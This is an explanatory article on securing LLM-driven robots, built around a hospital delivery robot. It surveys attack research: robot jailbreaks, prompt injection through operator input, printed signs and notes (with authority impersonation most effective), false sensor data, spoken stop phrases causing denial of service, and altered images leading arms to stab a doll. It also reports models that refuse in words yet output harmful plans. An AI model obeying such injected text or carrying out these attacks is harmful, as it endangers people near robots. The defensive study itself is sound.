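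Tsai and colleagues suggest giving the model its task and its safety requirements through separate inputs, with a record of who set each requirement. The robot's observations could activate or refine a requirement but not rewrite it. A "wet floor" sign could make the delivery robot slow down or choose another approved corridor, and a notice about a new laboratory could make it check with the ward, but only an authorised person could change the destination. Their paper reports no new experiments, and they leave open whether a trained model would maintain the separation when instructions conflict.

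An attacker can exploit even this limited influence. If any warning sign can stop the robot, anyone can stop it by printing one. Liu and colleagues' survey includes such an attack, called semantic denial of service, which repeatedly triggers a robot's safety responses so that it refuses tasks or stops. A robot that meets an unexpected warning should therefore wait only briefly before alerting staff.

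### When security and safety conflict

Requiring a password for an emergency stop would deter pranksters, but it would also prevent a visitor whose sleeve is caught in the robot's arm from stopping it. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computer systems that control physical processes, rules out any security measure that impairs safety. It recommends strict access control that doesn't hamper people's interaction with the machine. MITRE's *Human User Authentication* advises requiring a login before a device accepts commands, but acknowledges that strong multi-factor authentication isn't always feasible in industrial control systems.

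The hospital can resolve this by limiting what the emergency button does. Anyone should be able to press the red button on a robot, but it should stop only that robot, and restarting it should require a staff account. A prank would then delay one delivery. A network command that stops all 40 robots needs authentication, because an attacker could send it from another building.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Tsai and colleagues cite a test in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller allowed for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. With a hot drink, the gentler stop would be safer unless the arm would hit someone in the extra 0.14 seconds. A delivery robot that stops in a fire exit can block people's escape, so staff need a way to push it clear by hand.

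Encryption can interfere with control by adding delay. Kim (2018), in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2*, measured a loss of efficiency when ROS 2 used DDS security or a VPN (an encrypted tunnel), on both wired and wireless networks. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), a thesis that benchmarks the same two protections, reports that combining them poses the greatest challenge for computing load and latency.

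How much encryption delay matters depends on the control loop. If encryption delayed a stop command by 3 ms, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s would travel another 3.6 mm, which is negligible. But a loop that corrects the motors 1,000 times a second has only 1 ms per cycle, so the same delay would make it miss its deadline. The hospital can encrypt messages that cross the network and keep the fastest loop inside the motor controller. Engineers should measure the longest delays as well as the average, since NIST considers high jitter unacceptable in such systems.

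Checks on meaning face the same constraint, because a large model is too slow to judge every motor command. Liu and colleagues suggest running simple geometric checks at the controller's speed and using models for reviews that are less frequent, plus extra ones when something looks abnormal. The simple checks could keep the robot away from people, but the playroom delivery would need the slower review before the robot set off.

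An attack on a machine's availability can also lead someone to bypass a safety function, as BSI's *Safety of machinery* warns. On the ward, an attacker might trigger false obstacle alarms until a frustrated porter switches off the sensor.

### Joint analysis, separate evidence

A security team working alone might require a login for every command, including the stop button, which a safety team wants to work without one. *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe control actions, and Young and Leveson extended it to security as STPA-Sec. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes their work and a later method by Pereira and colleagues, which combines STPA with a NIST risk framework to automatically detect conflicts between safety and security constraints.

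In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that separate assessments can overlook risks from interactions between software, sensors and motors. False LiDAR data is both a security incident and a safety incident. An attacker's laser can cause the same failure as an unlucky reflection, and the robot has to avoid the visitor in either case.

There is good reason to analyse accidental failures and attacks together, but the evidence for each is different. Suppose two sensors each miss a person once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. An attacker who controls the program that reads both sensors can make them miss every time, so the one-in-a-million figure does not apply to an attack.

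*Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) notes that safety information is usually widely accessible, whereas threat analyses are sensitive. The hospital wants every porter to know where the arm could trap a hand, but it does not want them all to know which maintenance port lacks a password.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on translating "safety" and "security" into Chinese, describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly that keeps safety assurance and security assurance relatively independent but has them exchange information. It takes the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" to mean that a security problem may defeat a safety argument, not that safety and security are the same. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019) likewise places separate safety and security risk assessments within a higher-level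 one.

Separate evidence is dangerous when it depends on an assumption that nobody checks. A functional-safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industrial communication standards body, assumes that the underlying mechanisms provide adequate security, and its compliance tests don't cover security. The specification calls for a threat and risk analysis of the final application, so if the hospital used equipment built to it, someone would still have to do that analysis for the ward.

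*Safe-ROS* (2025) presents a formally verified safety function that monitors a robot and intervenes when necessary. In the demonstration, it shared hardware and some ROS packages with the robot it supervised, although the design allows separate hardware and sensors. A malicious library like the one Shen and colleagues built could corrupt the shared data, in which case the safety function could process every reading correctly and still fail to prevent a collision. *Safe-ROS* acknowledges that a full safety argument needs more than formal verification.

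The hospital should analyse safety and security together, keep the evidence in separate files, and list the security assumptions behind each safety claim. For example, it might claim in the safety file that the robot stops within 1.26 m from its top speed, assuming that the laser scan is accurate and reaches the safety controller on time. It would then have to show in the security file who could alter or delay that scan. If a technician finds a new way to do so, the safety claim no longer holds, and the robots should slow down or stay in their charging bays until someone fixes the flaw.

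## The operator path and forged requests

Suppose the delivery robot's log shows that a nurse told it to take sedatives to a public corridor, and she denies it. Somebody may have impersonated her, changed the destination of an order she really gave, or sent an old order again. Or she may have given the order herself, by mistake or on purpose. The hospital should treat these as separate threats. A stronger login makes impersonation harder, and signing messages makes changes to them detectable, but neither helps if she gave the order herself.

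The operator path covers every route by which people give the robot tasks or receive its status. The delivery robot has an app, a microphone and a remote-control link that a technician uses to drive it when it gets stuck.

| Threat | App | Microphone | Remote-control link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone impersonates an operator | A visitor picks up a phone that a nurse left logged in | A visitor plays a recording of a nurse's voice | An attacker's transmitter takes the place of the technician's controller |
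| Someone alters or replays a real request | Malicious software on the phone changes the destination after the nurse presses "send" | A compromised speech service returns different words | An attacker records a "forward" command and repeats it when someone is in the way |
| A real operator asks for something harmful | A nurse selects the wrong patient's medicine | A porter tells the robot to block a door as a joke | A technician drives the robot at a colleague |

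The app gives the hospital the best evidence of who made a request, because each request is tied to an account. The microphone gives the least evidence, and it also picks up bystanders who aren't trying to give an order. The remote-control link gives the most direct control of the robot, since the technician's commands don't pass through the planner model.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) divides remote operation into three trust zones (the operator, the communication link and the robot) and warns that authentication in one layer doesn't automatically extend to the next. The link designed in *ROS2 Connect* (Schott, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) shows where authentication can fall short. Its server ignores everything except login messages until a client presents a valid token, then forwards only the topics, services and actions that engineers have listed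 in advance. This keeps strangers out and prevents a technician's laptop from publishing on an unlisted topic. But if `/cmd_vel` is on the list, a logged-in client can send any velocity at any time, because nothing connects the login to a particular task.

The robot may also have connections that the hospital doesn't know about. Sabouri describes a 2025 disclosure that Unitree robots kept continuous connections to the manufacturer's servers, which could give outsiders access without the operator's knowledge. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, covers a flaw in the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. The robot's firmware had a bridge that passed network traffic into DDS without authentication. Combined with two other weaknesses, this let someone on the robot's local network take full control of it without impersonating an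 operator.

### What the DARKNAVY researchers demonstrated

In late 2025, researchers at DARKNAVY, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, took over Unitree humanoids in several demonstrations. The best known took place at GEEKCON, a security contest. The contest's page, GEEKCON (2025), lists a special award to Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws. It doesn't mention a voice command or an infection that spread between robots. The contest's rules forbid disclosure before the manufacturer has fixed the flaws, so the lack of detail is unsurprising. DARKNAVY founded the contest and employs both winners, so the award is not independent confirmation.

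A blog post, Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), gives a much fuller account. In that version, the team took over an internet-connected robot costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) through voice interaction alone. That robot then infected a second, offline robot over a short-range wireless connection in less than three minutes, although the post's full title suggests that the voice command hijacked the offline robot.

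The post identifies the connection as NFC, but that may be a misunderstanding. NFC normally works over a few centimetres, and the researchers' summary of a later talk refers to "near-field radios" and names Bluetooth and LoRa, a low-power radio system. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that two other researchers had found a Bluetooth flaw in four Unitree models that could let an infected robot compromise others within range. This makes the spread between robots plausible over Bluetooth, but it doesn't confirm what happened at the contest.

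The best first-hand evidence for the voice attack comes from that later talk, at the Chaos Communication Congress in Hamburg in December 2025. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao state that a single spoken or typed sentence overcame the restrictions on the robot's built-in language agent and let them run code with full administrator rights. By also exploiting a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, they could take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet, or any G1 according to their shorter summary. They don't mention GEEKCON or give a success rate. One working demonstration is enough to include the attack in a threat model, but not to estimate how often it would work.

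The violent scenes had a different cause. heise online's *39C3* describes a G1 punching a test dummy when it received a codeword. The researchers had achieved this by modifying the firmware, after two weeks analysing the protected control software, and not by talking the language model into violence. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, Qiao (2025) reports that a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller after about a minute and rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Qiao doesn't mention a voice command, and Xuangan Xiao of DARKNAVY explained that the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly.

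The language agent gave the researchers a way into the robot's computer, and someone who controls that computer can swing the robot's arm without going through the model. The delivery robot's translation module should therefore accept only listed skills and run without administrator rights. An attacker who completely fooled the planner model could then still misuse `drive_to`, but could not use the planner to install software.

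The researchers also took over a G1 through its ordinary radio remote control, without touching the robot or knowing its pairing password. According to heise online, the radio had no encryption and relied for authentication on a two-byte value, which has only 65,536 possibilities. Unitree replied that it could fix this only in the next generation of hardware. A hospital that had already bought such robots would therefore need to disable the radio or keep the robots away from patients.

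Xinmin Weekly (2025) quotes Xiao's advice that manufacturers fit an emergency stop that makes an attacking robot collapse, because nobody can safely run up to it and unplug it. A falling humanoid could injure someone too, though probably less badly than one that keeps attacking. The stop must not depend on the remote-control link, which the attacker controls in this scenario.

### From a model's agreement to a movement

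Researchers began testing in 2024 whether the refusals built into chatbots would protect robots. Alexander Robey and colleagues developed RoboPAIR, which automatically finds prompts that make a robot's model accept harmful tasks. They tested it on the Unitree Go2 robot dog with GPT-3.5, on a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a GPT-4o planner, and on Dolphins, a language model for self-driving cars. They reported success rates that often reached 100%. The Go2 was a commercial product. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, lists Boston Dynamics' Spot and Figure's humanoid among the other robots that companies had connected to ChatGPT.

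BadRobot, another early project, had more mixed results. According to Huang and colleagues, it showed that improvised attempts often failed to produce any physical action. It also found that a model may refuse a command in words while still producing a plan that the robot can execute. A filter that reads only the model's reply would record a refusal even as the robot carried out the plan, so the hospital has to check the plan itself.

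Huang and colleagues explain that an attacker needs a valid sequence of commands that fits the robot's software and physical limits. Prompts designed for chatbots often produce plans with logical errors or invented functions. If the delivery robot's planner model outputs a plan to throw a tray, the translation module has no `throw` skill to call. If the plan is instead to drive down a corridor at 3 m/s, the call is valid but the gateway rejects the speed, though the same trip may go ahead at 0.8 m/s.

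The probability that one attempt causes harmful motion is

P(motion) = P(agrees) × P(executable | agrees) × P(passes the gateway | executable).

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.045. An experiment that counted only the model's agreement would give a success rate of 90%, although the robot moved in 4.5% of trials. But attackers can try again, and if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%. Badly formed plans are also likely to stop fewer attacks as models get better at writing correct ones.

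*A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks that arrived through the operator's text field. GPT-4o had to guide a simulated robot to a red can within 100 seconds. Some of the false instructions were obviously dangerous, such as an order to drive into a wall. Others sounded reasonable but turned the robot away from the can.

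Before each movement, software compared the planned distance with the free space the LiDAR had measured. If the movement was unsafe, the model had to propose another, and repeated failures ended the trial. Such a check can stop the robot from driving into the wall, but not necessarily from turning away from the can, because every movement on the wrong route may be safe.

Zhang and colleagues also warned the model in its prompt that the instruction might come from an attacker, and asked it to judge whether each input was an attack. They report an overall improvement of about 30.8%. This figure combines relative gains in detecting attacks with changes in task performance and subtracts a penalty for longer responses, so it doesn't mean that 30.8% fewer attacks succeeded.

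All these models are old by 2026 standards, so their success rates poorly predict those of a current planner model. The DARKNAVY demonstration shows that at least one commercial robot's language agent was still vulnerable in late 2025. Chang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with misleading signs rather than operators' orders. A newer model may refuse far more harmful requests, but it still can't tell from a polite, ordinary sentence whether a nurse or a visitor wrote it.

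### Building a mission grant

The hospital can record the operator's authority in a mission grant, a signed, time-limited record that ordinary software creates and checks. When the nurse requests a delivery in the app, the hospital's task server checks her account and role, fills in the grant, signs it and sends it to the robot. The blood-sample delivery might have this one:

| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
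|---|---|---|
| Operator | Nurse account 2214, Ward 6 | Nobody could trace the order to an account |
| Robot | Robot 17 | Someone could send the same grant to the other 39 robots |
| Task | Take one sample rack from Ward 6 to laboratory reception | Someone could use the grant for a different delivery |
| Permitted actions | Drive on approved routes at up to 0.8 m/s; pick up one rack; hand it over at reception | A misled planner model could open the medicine drawer |
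| Expiry | 14:35, which is 30 minutes after signing | Someone could hold the grant back and release it at night |
| One-time number | 80413 | Someone could repeat the delivery |
| Signature | The task server's signature over the six fields above | Anyone could write a grant or change one |

The task server signs each grant with a private key, and every robot has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Storing the private key securely is a separate problem. If m is the content of the other six fields, the server computes s = Sign(private key, m), and the controller gateway accepts the grant only if Verify(public key, m, s) succeeds. The check fails if even one character of m changes after signing.

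The task server should take the list of permitted actions from a fixed template for each type of delivery. If the planner model wrote the list, an injected instruction could add access to the medicine drawer before the server signed it.

Suppose an attacker on the hospital network writes a *forged* grant that sends robot 17 to the pharmacy. The fields look right, but the signature check fails because the attacker doesn't have the private key. The check also fails if the attacker intercepts the nurse's real grant and replaces "laboratory reception" with "public corridor".

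Next, the attacker records the genuine grant and sends a *replayed* copy at 14:20, after the robot has delivered the rack. The signature is valid and the grant hasn't expired, but robot 17 rejects the copy because it has already used number 80413. Robot 18 has never received that number, so it would reject a copy only because the robot field names robot 17. Each robot must keep used numbers in storage that survives a restart, at least until the grants expire. Otherwise the attacker could force a restart and try again.

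An expiry time protects against an attacker who blocks the original grant and releases it the following night. The grant's number is still unused and its signature is still valid, so the robot can detect the delay only by checking the time. The attacker must therefore be unable to set the robot's clock back.

Either the task server or the gateway can block an *over-broad* request. The task server won't sign a porter's request for a medicine delivery if the porter's account covers only linen. If the nurse has a valid grant for the samples but a notice on a door causes the planner model to try to open the medicine drawer on the way, the gateway rejects that call because the grant doesn't include it.

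Spoken requests need an extra step because they aren't signed. The robot can turn "Take these blood samples to the lab" into a draft task on its screen, and the nurse can approve it by tapping her staff badge. A technician's remote-control session also needs a grant, perhaps limited to one robot, ten minutes and 0.3 m/s, but stopping a robot should never require one.

### Valid grants for bad orders

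If a visitor sends an order from the nurse's unlocked phone, the task server finds a genuine account with the right role and signs the grant. Every later check passes, and the log records the nurse as the sender. Logging out idle phones quickly would help. Requiring a badge tap for orders involving medicines would also help, unless the visitor has the nurse's badge too.

A grant doesn't make a harmful order safe either. A nurse may be authorised to order sedatives but send them to the children's playroom. The hospital can block the cases it foresees, for example by having the task server refuse to send medicines to rooms without a locked cabinet. But a delivery of medicine for the wrong patient on the right ward looks ordinary, and only someone who knows the patients is likely to notice the mistake.

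Speaker recognition compares a voice with stored samples and accepts it if the similarity is above a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more strangers but also more staff. If nurses gave 1,000 spoken orders a day and the system wrongly rejected 2% of them, 20 orders a day would fail, perhaps more if the nurses wore masks. A recording of a nurse may pass because it really is her voice. Asking for a random phrase would defeat a simple recording, but software that imitates her voice could speak the phrase too. The hospital could reasonably use speaker recognition to prioritise routine deliveries or as extra evidence in the log, but the robot shouldn't open a medicine drawer based on a voice match alone.

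Confirmation prompts can catch mistakes and some attacks if they show what the robot will do. The task server should generate the prompt from the grant's fields, because a summary by the planner model might read "Deliver supplies as requested" even when the destination has changed. If the attacker controls the nurse's phone, even an accurate prompt is unreliable, because the phone can display "laboratory" while approving "corridor". The robot's own screen is a better place to confirm a risky delivery, because the attacker would have to compromise it too.

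Confirmation prompts become useless when there are too many. If the 40 robots handle 1,000 deliveries a day and one request in 10,000 is false, staff will see a false request about once every ten days. By then they will have approved nearly 10,000 genuine ones, many while a patient was waiting, and they may well approve the false one without reading it. An attacker can exploit this approval fatigue by repeating a request until somebody presses "yes". The hospital could require confirmation only for controlled drugs, unusual destinations and changes to a delivery in progress. After two refusals, the server should block the request and alert security staff.

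Defences of this kind have had less testing in real use than encryption or login checks. Sabouri places communication protections at levels 7 to 9 on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, and most perception and operator defences at levels 3 to 5. Much of the evidence comes from cars, drones and industrial machines, and the survey includes only 15 sources that tested four-legged robots directly. A hospital shouldn't assume that a confirmation screen that worked in a laboratory will also work on a busy ward.

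### False status messages

An attacker can also use the operator path to send false status to the operator. If the app shows "Delivered" while the medicine drawer stands open in a corridor, nobody goes to look. False status can also lead an honest operator to cause the harm. Suppose a technician takes over a robot that appears to be stuck and reverses it. The screen is replaying a video of an empty corridor, so the technician doesn't see the patient behind the robot. This can happen even though the technician's login is genuine, the grant is valid and the command is the one the technician intended.

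The robot should sign each status message and include the mission's one-time number, the time and a counter. Someone on the network then can't alter a message or pass off an old one as new. An attacker might still block the messages, so the app must not present the last status as current and should show the age of the last message. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s could be 12 m from its displayed position after ten seconds without a message. A remote-control session should also stop the robot when the video lags.

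Signatures don't help if the attacker controls the software that produces the robot's status reports, as Shen and colleagues did with their robot arm. Staff then need evidence that the robot's software can't alter, such as the lift's log. If robot 17 reports that it is waiting in Ward 6 but the lift's log shows that it has just gone to the ground floor, the task server should suspend the robot's grant and send someone to find it.

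## Scene text, speech and sensor readings

A visitor with no hospital account can't get a mission grant, but can still change what the planner model receives by taping a notice to a door, shouting near the microphone or smearing a camera lens. Researchers have measured how often models act on such input, although many of the experiments examine only the model's plan and don't run it on a robot.

### From a door sign to a plan

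Suppose the delivery robot reaches the laboratory with its blood samples. Beneath the door plate, someone has taped a notice saying the laboratory is closed and samples go to a store room. The words can reach the planner model in two ways. In one design, optical character recognition (OCR) software turns the writing into text, which the robot adds to the scene description and then to the prompt. In the other, the planner is a vision-language model that receives the camera image directly, so a filter has no separate text to inspect.

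Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write a model of the second kind as

y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p)).

Here f_v converts the image I into numbers, f_t does the same for the text prompt p, and the language model f_l combines the two into an output y. Both sets of numbers lie in a shared space, so the model can connect the word "laboratory" in a request with a door plate in a picture. The model can often identify which words came from the picture, but the formula does not prevent those words from determining y.

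If the notice redirects the robot, the plan contains a `drive_to` call for the store room instead of laboratory reception. Text that had only been information about the corridor has then set the destination. The hospital can intervene before the notice reaches the model, while the model processes it, or when the call reaches the gateway.

### Printed notes and coloured baskets

In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested how often a printed note changes a robot's plan. They photographed a table with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a note, then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B to plan a robot arm's next move. The correct plan always put a piece of fruit in the blue basket. An attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the attacker wanted.

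The experiment used 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting, with three table layouts and three commands. It ran every combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 21 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 3 = 5,670 trials. The hostile notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini and 5.0% with Qwen. The greeting never produced an attacker's result. Success depended heavily on the kind of note. The ranges below cover the three commands.

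| Kind of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect signage: a label for a place | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Task redefinition: a new sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Authority impersonation: a claimed official order | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
| Conflict injection: a contradiction of the command | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |

The zeros for labels offer limited reassurance, because a model that trusted a label might not have known which basket it referred to. None of the five labels named a colour, and every note lay on the table below the row of baskets. A false sign fixed to a hospital door would be less ambiguous.

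More explicit commands made the two weaker models easier to mislead. When the command named only the blue basket, the notes succeeded in 19.2% of trials with GPT-4o and 21.3% with Gemini. When it spelled out the whole sorting rule, the rates rose to 31.8% and 41.2%. Notes that proposed a new rule succeeded only when the command already contained a rule to replace. A hospital that adds "samples go to reception, linen goes to the laundry" to the prompt may therefore give a notice a rule to replace. A notice could not change the same rule if it were stored in the gateway's settings.

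The models were also more consistent than the averages suggest. One note succeeded every time with Gemini under two of the commands and never with the other two models. If the hospital runs 40 robots on the same model, a hostile notice may well mislead nearly all of them or none, rather than about a quarter.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model mentioned the note when explaining its plan, so better vision wouldn't have prevented them. Figures from Samarakoon and colleagues imply that Qwen followed roughly 21% of the notes it mentioned, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen complied in about 90 trials and mentioned but rejected the note in about 345, or 20.2% of the 1,710 attacks that failed. This contradicts their statement that Qwen complied whenever it mentioned a note. They attribute the low success rate of attacks on Qwen mainly to inattention, but the figures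 suggest some real resistance as well. However, the study sorted the explanations by keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reveal why it chose a basket.

The experiment scored plans made from still images and did not run them on a robot arm. A gateway might have rejected some of the plans, and a moving camera might have missed some of the notes. The three models are also no longer current. *LEASH* (2026) describes a stricter benchmark, which runs both in simulation and on a physical robot and records harm from an injection only if the robot executes the injected instruction.

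Samarakoon and colleagues wrote their notes in advance and did not refine them against each model. Burbano and colleagues did refine their signs, using software that searches for wording and an appearance that work across a set of images, so that a sign still works from views it wasn't designed for. In one example, a driving system that used GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but proceeded when the researchers changed only the sign's colours.

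The attacker in *CHAI* has no access to the vehicle or its software, but can query the model beforehand and knows its standing instructions. The best success rates were 95.5% for a drone system that tracks objects, 81.8% for the driving system and 72.8% for simulated drone landings. With a real robotic vehicle, the rate reached at least 87% under varying light and viewing angles. These are all peak results, and none comes from a robot with a gateway like the hospital's. They show that printed text can work outside carefully controlled images, and that 27% isn't an upper limit for an attacker who prepares.

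### A label that is also the command

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, extended the experiment to movement, using a simulated TurtleBot3 robot on ROS 2. The robot reads a label on an object and passes the text to a language model, whose answer determines whether the robot goes to zone A or zone B. An attack succeeded if the robot headed for zone B instead of zone A. Dorzhiev tested three attack labels 100 times each on five models, and the average success rate was 83.5%.

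| Model | Openly cancels the earlier instruction | Imitates a system message | Imitates the model's own formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99% | 93% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 61% attack success rate is probably too low. Dorzhiev counted 15 runs in which the model answered too late as failed attacks, and without them the rate would be 61 of 85, or about 72%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no safer than Gemma, which has about four billion parameters, but the comparison included only one model of each size, and the two came from different families.

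The main weakness of the experiment is that the label itself gives the robot its task. In the harmless version, the label sends the robot to zone A. There is no separate command like the nurse's, so the model receives two conflicting instructions through the channel it is supposed to obey. On the delivery robot, that would resemble someone adding a sentence to the nurse's request. The high rates therefore don't show that a robot given a separate command would abandon it because of a sign. Samarakoon and colleagues kept the command separate from the note and found much lower rates, but their models and notes were also different.

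The tests of the image and audio channels were smaller. For images, Dorzhiev generated five pictures of text, one of them blurred, and the OCR software recovered the instruction from every attack picture. OCR can therefore pass on an attack intact, but the test didn't measure how often a moving camera would read a sheet of paper at an angle. For audio, he transcribed synthetic speech once with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and gave DeepSeek each transcript 30 times. Two attacks succeeded every time. The third succeeded in 29 of 30 runs even though its transcript had a word error rate of 91.7%, so the hospital shouldn't count poor transcription as a defence. As with the labels, the transcript was the robot's only source of instructions.

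Dorzhiev also built a filter that blocked every attack it was designed for but failed in 10.2% of trials with disguised attacks. Filters of this kind can reduce the number of attacks that succeed, but they can't be relied on to control what a sign or a voice may change.

### False obstacles

For the third channel, software on the simulated robot sorted 360 laser readings into eight directions and described each as clear or close in the model's standing instructions. An attacker on the robot's network published false scans ten times a second. A false obstacle ahead made the robot turn left, and false obstacles on all sides made it stop. It also stopped when the false scans showed only the way ahead as clear. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all 90 attacks succeeded, 30 of each type.

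Dorzhiev acknowledges that someone who can publish false scans on this unsecured network could also publish velocity commands and drive the robot directly, but argues that false scans are harder to notice. The model itself issues the movement command, so a monitor that accepts any command from the model would let it through, and the log would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles. That is a good reason to include false scans in the threat model, but the 100% figure isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to language models, because a conventional navigation program with no way to check its scanner would also have stopped or turned. The experiment also had no live scanner, so it didn't test whether false readings would work alongside real ones.

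All three attacks created false obstacles, and none hid a real one. A false obstacle delays the delivery robot or makes it take a detour, but a hidden one could cause a collision, so the hospital should test both kinds of attack.

Some false scans would be easy to spot. In Dorzhiev's simulation, a clear direction reads 3.5 m and a blocked one 0.3 m. For the reading to drop from 3.5 m to 0.3 m between scans 0.1 s apart, an object coming straight at the robot would have to travel at 3.2 / 0.1 = 32 m/s. In a single direction, such a drop could still be a person stepping out of a doorway, so the robot should stop first. If all eight directions drop at once, the robot should stop and report a sensor fault. This check wouldn't catch every false scan. Access control on the ROS 2 graph could keep Dorzhiev's attacker from publishing scans, but it wouldn't prevent an attack with a laser pointed at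 the scanner.

### Words that stop a robot

A bystander can't start a delivery by speaking if the gateway requires a mission grant. But a bystander may be able to stop one, because the hospital wants a robot to react when anybody shouts a warning. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how easily an attacker could exploit this. They gave four models a household task, computer-generated pictures of a home and a transcript of nearby speech, and inserted into the transcript short phrases that sounded like stop commands or hazard warnings. An attacker could supply such phrases through a hidden loudspeaker, or through a compromised speech-recognition service, which might reach a whole fleet at once.

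When the prompt treated speech as trustworthy, the five most effective phrases made the models stop in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. Direct orders to stop worked better than descriptions of hazards, which the models could partly check against the picture. The most effective description was of a fault inside a motor, which the models could not rule out from any camera image.

Three different warnings in succession stopped the models more often (79.2% to 98.3% of trials) than one warning repeated three times (29.2% to 80.0%). Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency. On the delivery robot, all the warnings would have come through one microphone, so its software should count them as one source until a camera, a smoke detector or a member of staff confirms them.

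Removing much of Qwen3-VL's safety training didn't make it stop less often. The modified version stopped in 14.5% of trials, against 13.8% for the original. These rates are lower because they average over weaker phrases and defensive prompts. At least in this model, the readiness to stop seems to come from following instructions in general.

Prompting the models to treat all speech as unreliable cut the average stop rate from 67.6% to 11.7%, but Qwen3-VL often replied that it had noted the warning instead of continuing its task. Counting these replies and false alerts, the attack disrupted 98% of trials. The same model often stalled without an attack, and subtracting those cases leaves an increase of 31.5 percentage points. With this prompt, all four models also responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazard warnings. It's unclear how much the prompt contributed to this, since the individual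 hazard descriptions had stopped the models in only 1.7% to 10.9% of trials across all prompts combined.

These results come from single decisions and short conversations in simulation, not from moving robots. Still, they give the hospital reason not to let the planner model decide how the robot responds to a shout. Simple software could detect the word "stop", halt the robot for ten seconds and check its other sensors. If the hospital allows three pauses per trip, a prankster can delay the blood samples by 30 seconds before the robot alerts staff and continues at 0.3 m/s. The robot would not pause for a fourth shout, which could be genuine, so this limit is acceptable only if the emergency button and the safety controller can stop the robot without relying on the microphone.

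### Blurred and altered images

An attacker who can reach the video feed can alter what the model sees without placing a sign in the scene. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) covers an experiment called *You Can't See Everything* by Robocurve, a company that tests robot safety. Five models controlled a pair of robot arms and received instructions for five hazardous tasks, such as stabbing an object on the table that was actually a baby doll. The researchers showed the models clear images, blurred images, or images altered to make the scene look harmless. The altered images showed an apple in place of the doll.

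| Images | Attempts in 300 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | about 88% |
| Altered | 291 | 97% |

According to the news site Arab48, two of the models came from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, and the researchers ran each model 12 times on each task with each kind of image. They counted attempts, whether or not the arms finished the task. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of control, since they both altered the video and gave the dangerous instruction.

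The 97% is the least surprising result, because a model that sees an apple has little reason to refuse to put a knife in it. This figure shows that the models relied on their camera images. The figure for blurred images matters more to a hospital, because blur doesn't require an attacker, and disinfectant on a lens might be enough to cause it. The models could have declined to use a knife on something they couldn't identify, but they usually went ahead.

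The 27% rate for clear images isn't dependable either. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* covers an earlier Robocurve test, from September 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 177 of 200 hazardous tasks with unaltered images. The two tests used partly different tasks, so comparing them can't explain why the rates differ. *SayDo* (2026) found that six frontier models chose unsafe actions in 14% of cases in a chat and 47% when they controlled a simulated robot. In 73% of the unsafe episodes, the model identified the hazard before acting, so seeing a hazard clearly isn't enough to prevent unsafe actions.

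On the delivery robot, an altered image could cause harm even if the nurse's order is proper. If the video makes the wrong patient's rack look like the right one, the grant is still valid and the gateway receives an ordinary `pick_up` call. An independent barcode scanner at the pickup point, like the one at the laboratory, would catch the mistake.

Blur is easier to deal with. The robot could read a test card on the wall of its charging bay each morning and stay there if it can't make out the letters from two metres. If the image blurs during a trip, the software could stop the arm from picking anything up until someone cleans the lens. Neither measure would detect a forged image, which can be sharp.

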